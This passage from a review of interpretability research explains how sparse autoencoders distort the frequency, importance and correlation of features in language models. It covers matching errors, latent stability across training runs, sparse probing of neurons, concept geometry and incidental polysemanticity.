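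They conclude that the autoencoders are the bottleneck, not the linear representation hypothesis, which holds by construction in this data. The benchmark shows that autoencoders fail even when every feature is linear, but nonlinear features could cause further trouble in real models. The synthetic directions are also chosen without regard to the correlations, whereas trained toy networks arrange correlated features in particular ways. The benchmark therefore can't show how well autoencoders perform when correlation affects both when features fire and how their directions are arranged.

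*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic data to check whether popular autoencoder tests track true quality. It has separate reference scores for whether the latents point in the right directions and whether they fire at the right times.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a small audit from July 2026, shows that a latent's decoder direction can match a feature much more closely than its firing does. The audit starts from a toy network that represents 22 features well in eight dimensions. It matches each feature to the latent with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring sign, then removes that latent on inputs where only that feature is active.

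In a deliberately poor autoencoder with 13 active latents per input, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired for their feature, so removing them had no effect. The paper's abstract reports this for up to 77 percent of features that pass the usual similarity threshold of 0.90. But only one of the 17 passed that threshold, so the figure mostly reflects bad matches. In a more controlled rerun, 3 of the 18 features above the threshold had a match that never fired. In a good autoencoder with four active latents, 2 of 22 features had such a match.

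All five of these cases come from antipodal pairs, and the similarity was at least 0.98 in each. For example, features 1 and 8 point in opposite directions, and the same latent was the best match for both. It fired on every input with feature 1 but on none with feature 8, because a latent can't be negative. The latent's direction could still be used to control feature 8, since forcing the latent's value below zero strongly raised that feature's output and had little effect on the others.

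Taking the sign into account when matching would have avoided this. The audit also examined only the closest latent, and another of the 128 may well have responded to feature 8. So the result is better evidence that a common way of matching latents to features is flawed than that the autoencoder lost these features.

The same audit compared an autoencoder for GPT-2 with 83 concepts defined by handwritten prompts. Only seven concepts had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven matched latents never fired. Seven is too few to estimate a rate. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This could mean that the latent mixes several concepts or that the estimates of the concepts' directions were poor.

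### Effects on frequency, importance and correlation

The errors affect the three quantities in different ways:

| Error | Frequency | Importance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | The missing feature has no count of its own | The latent's score includes part of the missing feature | The pair can't appear in the results |
| Absorption | Too low for the general feature | Moves from the general feature to the specific one | Features that occur together seem to exclude each other |
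| Splitting | Divided among several latents | Divided among several latents | One feature looks like several exclusive ones |
| L0 too low | Too low in total | Scores include parts of correlated features | Latents compete for too few places |
| Match with the wrong sign | Zero | Zero under ablation | No co-activation with anything |

In the dog and spaniel example, suppose that removing either feature raises the loss by 1 whenever it is present, and that the effects add up. The true average effects are then 0.10 for "dog" and 0.02 for "spaniel". With absorption, removing the "dog" latent raises the average loss by only 0.08, while removing the "spaniel" latent deletes both features and raises it by 0.04, so "spaniel" seems twice as important as it is. The error in the co-activation probability is worse, because the latents are never active together even though the features are on 2 percent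 of inputs.

The choice of L0 affects the whole dictionary, because the frequencies of all the latents add up to the average L0. If 200 features are active on a typical token but the autoencoder allows only 50 active latents, the frequencies add up to a quarter of what they should, even if every direction is correct. A TopK autoencoder also creates negative correlations between latents, even if the underlying features are independent. Because exactly k latents are active on every token, the covariances between one latent's on-off state and those of all the others must add up to minus that latent's own variance.

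If researchers can label a concept, they can use a linear probe to check how often it occurs and what it occurs with. They can also compare autoencoders of several widths, which can reveal feature splitting. Neither check works for a feature that no one has thought to label and that every autoencoder in the comparison mixes with neighbouring features.

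## Tests of the account in trained networks

In the toy models, a narrow layer tends to drop features that are rare or unimportant, lets sparse features share dimensions, and arranges features according to which ones occur together. It is hard to check whether language models do the same, because nobody has a list of the features a model could have represented but didn't. Researchers instead start from concepts they can name, such as cities or French text, or from the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

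### How common a concept must be to get a latent

For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, researchers at Anthropic chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt naming it and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model then explained what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept.

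Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency in text was slightly below 1/N, where N is the autoencoder's number of live latents. The three autoencoders had about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live latents, so the largest one had latents for much rarer concepts. Multiplying each frequency by N made the three curves of this chance against frequency nearly coincide.

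The researchers tentatively suggest that Zipf's law may explain this. If the r-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/r, an autoencoder with latents for the N most common concepts has a frequency cut-off proportional to 1/N. In that case, the cut-off comes from the size of the autoencoder, and the network may represent many rarer concepts.

There is good evidence that a network's activations can contain features that a sparse autoencoder misses. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. A concept without its own latent may still be represented by a combination of latents, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two autoencoders for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536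 latents. The larger one had 657 latents unlike any in the smaller one. When these latents were active, the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions were considerably worse on average, so the activations contained information that it had failed to capture.

The cut-off is therefore better evidence about autoencoders than about language models. Anthropic also trained its autoencoders on text very similar to the model's own training data, so the result can't separate the effects of frequency in the two datasets.

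*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tests the network without an autoencoder. It studies relations between a subject and an object, such as "has the capital", which links France to Paris. The researchers counted how often subjects and objects appeared together in the pretraining text. At different points in training, they measured how well a linear map plus a constant could reproduce the model's step from subject to object. Relations whose subjects and objects appeared together more often were much more likely to have such a linear representation. This result doesn't show that the network drops rare relations, because it could store them in a form that a linear map doesn't capture.

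### Do frequent latents recur across training runs?

If a feature is prominent in the activations, autoencoders trained from different random seeds should all learn it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents from different seeds on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Only 42 percent of latents were shared, and 30 percent were in a larger autoencoder for Llama 3 8B. The latents that fired most often tended to appear in every run, although many unmatched latents also fired often.

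*Position* (2025), a paper that urges researchers to prioritise consistency between runs, breaks down the similarity by frequency for another autoencoder on Pythia-160M.

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity to match in another run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

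An autoencoder can favour frequent features even if the network doesn't. The same paper trained autoencoders with 80 latents on synthetic data with 800 known features, divided into ten groups of unequal frequency. The feature directions were random, so common features had no advantage in the data except their frequency. Each group received latents roughly in proportion to its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common as another received about 2.6 times as many. The autoencoder also recovered the more common group's features more accurately.

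Low agreement between runs can also occur when an autoencoder has spare latents, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the autoencoder is too small. With 160 latents for 80 equally common features, the autoencoders had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to one another. Several latents could fit the same feature, and these could differ between runs.

Later studies suggest that how often a latent fires only weakly predicts whether it will reappear in other training runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Latents that reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs fired on an average of 0.44 percent of tokens, compared with 0.18 percent for latents that reappeared in at most 5 percent. But Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature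 Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found frequency much less useful for predicting the stability of individual latents. They scored each predictor by how often it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above an unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5. Frequency scored 0.61 in Pythia-70M and 0.49 in GPT-2 small. Six statistics from a single training run, including frequency, together scored 0.87 and 0.82 in the same two models.

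These results are compatible because Lim and colleagues excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million, and similarity in the table above falls most steeply below 54 firings per million. Rarity therefore seems to make latents unreliable mainly at the bottom of the frequency range.

In Pythia-70M, the best single predictor of a latent's stability was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between the latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same autoencoder, with a score of 0.82. Lim and colleagues had expected crowded latents to be less stable, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in placing each direction. As a control, they randomly rotated the comparison autoencoder, which preserves its geometry but destroys any correspondence between the two runs, and crowding then predicted stability no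 better than chance.

One possible explanation is that autoencoders reliably give many latents to common or important topics, as they did with the common groups in the synthetic data. But stability also depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. In Pythia-70M, 64 percent of latents were stable when 64 could be active at once, but only 3 percent were stable when 256 could be active.

### Importance is harder to test

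Gerasimov and colleagues also compared how much stable and unstable latents matter. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for the unstable latents' lower frequency. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more. But the unstable latents from different runs spanned much the same subspace, so they were not simply noise. The runs seem to have found similar information and divided it differently.

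This is evidence that autoencoders find important features more consistently. It doesn't show whether language models drop unimportant features, because ablation only measures the importance of features that a model already represents. Testing this would require an independent estimate of importance, such as how much better a small model predicts text when its input includes whether the feature is present.

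### Rare phrases and dedicated neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied how sparsity affects individual neurons using sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that can use only a few neurons. It probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Their rare features included 21 compound words, such as "social security", that mean something different from their separate words. In early layers, they found many neurons that distinguished a compound word almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons fired for many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the data, because the three neurons share few other triggers.

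Features that represent two-word phrases are well suited to superposition. There are far more phrases than neurons, and a token can complete only one two-word phrase, so the co-activation probability q is zero for any two phrases. Gurnee and colleagues also worked out that a layer storing many phrases in a few neurons should have large input weights and strongly negative biases. They found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers.

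Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Setting one neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8 percent on average. In the largest model, ablating one such neuron raised it by only 0.2 percent. The contrast with compound words fits the toy models, since a context is active on many consecutive tokens and can affect most predictions there. But contexts and compound words differ in more than sparsity, and the two were compared in different layers.

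Sparse probing can mislead in two ways. A neuron that appears dedicated to one feature may also respond to another that is rare in the test data. One neuron identified the titles of research papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the full data, and the rest were section headings. A probe may also need several neurons because the feature is a combination of simpler ones. For example, a model could represent "living female soccer player" with three neurons that each have one clear meaning.

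The toy models also suggest that wider layers should give more features their own dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average. But the number hardly changed for compound words and parts of speech, and some features spread across more neurons. A larger model may replace one neuron for capital letters with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and words capitalized for emphasis.

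Anthropic's comparison of latents with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet also suggests that most features don't have their own neuron. For 82 percent of the latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

Common measures can exaggerate how many features a neuron mixes. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs with different meanings may contain the same word. A neuron that fires for both a river bank and a savings bank may only be detecting the word "bank".

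### Do features that occur together lie close together?

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested whether latents that are active in the same passages have similar directions. They used an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and recorded which latents fired in each 256-token block of 50,000 documents. Their most successful measure of co-occurrence was the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two on-off variables:

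φ = (q − p_i p_j) / √( p_i(1 − p_i) p_j(1 − p_j) )

Here p and q are shares of blocks, not of tokens. The researchers grouped the latents by co-occurrence and, separately, by the cosine similarity of their directions. The two groupings agreed far more than expected by chance. For example, latents that fire on code and mathematics tended to lie close together.

They shuffled the labels of the direction-based groups as a control, and the original agreement was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled results. They also trained a classifier to predict a latent's co-occurrence group from its direction, and it beat classifiers given random directions by 74 standard deviations. These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure the strength of the relationship. With 16,000 latents, even a weak association can be many standard deviations from zero.

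Latents that are active on the same token also tend to have similar directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.29 between them, while random directions would average zero. This figure is hard to interpret without comparing it to the figure for latents that are not active together, because a component common to all the directions would also raise it.

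The method doesn't guarantee these results. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that similarity of direction and similarity of activation can vary independently, even when reconstruction is exact. But errors in the autoencoder, such as absorption, could also produce these results. In the earlier example, "dog" and "spaniel" have perpendicular directions in the network, but the "spaniel" latent writes both, so its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with that of the "dog" latent. The two latents never fire on the same token, but they would often fire in the same 256-token block. Neither shuffled labels nor random directions control for absorption.

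Splitting can also create groups of similar latents. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest autoencoder corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. But near-duplicates probably don't explain most of the pattern. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that latents in language models are much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but that few are extremely close.

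The bag-of-words models of Prieto and colleagues give a better reason to think that networks arrange features this way, because the true features are known and related words still cluster. If language models do the same, it suggests that their layers have too few dimensions to keep correlated features at right angles. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, correlated features lie side by side only under that constraint.

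The compound-word neurons show that features that never occur together can share neurons. The toy models also predict that such features share neurons more often than features that do occur together. Testing this prediction would require comparing the two kinds of feature pair at equal frequencies and in the same layer.

### Incidental polysemanticity

Neurons may also mix features when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity and attribute it to random initial weights combined with regularisation or noise during training. They present this mechanism as an additional cause of polysemantic neurons that can operate alongside superposition.

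A toy autoencoder shows how a feature can come to be represented by a single neuron. It has at least as many neurons as features, only one feature is active at a time, and training penalises the sum of the absolute values of each feature's weights. Each feature starts with small random weights on all the neurons. Training increases these weights in proportion to their size, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from each. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, and each feature usually ends up on the neuron where its initial weight was largest.

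Two features have the same largest neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and one feature has to give up the neuron. If the signs are opposite, they form an antipodal pair. This causes no error because the features are never active together, so training has no reason to separate them. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

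n² / (4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed well with the formula.

The assumption that features never occur together is important because if both members of an antipodal pair are sometimes active at the same time, the model makes errors that it could avoid by using a spare neuron. Most unrelated features in text rarely occur together, so separating them may reduce the error only slightly, but we can't calculate from the formula how many pairs would remain.

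Both causes can produce the same antipodal pair, so observing that a neuron is polysemantic isn't enough to determine why. Other observations could help distinguish the two causes.

| Observation | If space is short | If features collided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| The layer has more recoverable features than dimensions | Expected | Not explained |
| Researchers widen the layer | Sharing mostly ends once every feature has room | Shared neurons become rarer only in proportion to 1/m |
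| Researchers retrain from new random weights | Correlations in the data can lead to similar groupings | Groupings mostly change |
| Researchers move one feature to another neuron | Loss rises because other features lose room | Loss stays the same or falls |

Some parts of language models clearly have too few dimensions or neurons to give each feature its own. Their output matrices typically have far more token directions than dimensions, and there are far more common phrases than neurons in an early layer. Incidental polysemanticity is more plausible where a layer has fewer useful features than neurons, but researchers can't identify such layers without a reliable count of features.

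Evidence from separately trained models also counts against chance as the only cause. Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that polysemantic structures transfer between language models with different architectures and training regimes. If features collided entirely at random, each model should have its own groupings. However, chance collisions could also produce some similarity between models if training separates colliding features that often occur together and leaves the other collisions in place.

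Moving features to other neurons would be more informative, because it would show whether a model could separate them without increasing its loss. Lecomte and colleagues call for research on this trade-off between performance and polysemanticity, to learn how much polysemanticity is avoidable in trained networks.

### Changing the training data

The most direct test would be to add invented concepts to a language model's training data and control their statistics. Researchers could train otherwise identical models in which:

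- **Frequency varies.** The same concept appears in ten documents or ten thousand.
- **Importance varies.** A concept appears equally often in each version, but it helps to predict the following words in only one of them.
- **Correlation varies.** Two concepts have fixed frequencies, but they appear together in one version and never in the other.

Because the researchers would know where each concept occurs, they could use linear probes to measure how well the network represents it. They could also separately vary how often the concept occurs in the autoencoder's training data. If a probe can find the concept in the network, but the autoencoder learns a latent for it only when it is common in that data, the limitation is in the autoencoder.

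Nobody appears to have run this set of experiments on a language model. In the closest experiment, which used word embeddings, Karkada and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences between months. The months still formed a circle because they also co-occurred with other seasonal words, so deleting the links between a few familiar words is a weak test of whether correlation determines geometry. With invented concepts, researchers could control every context in which the words appear.
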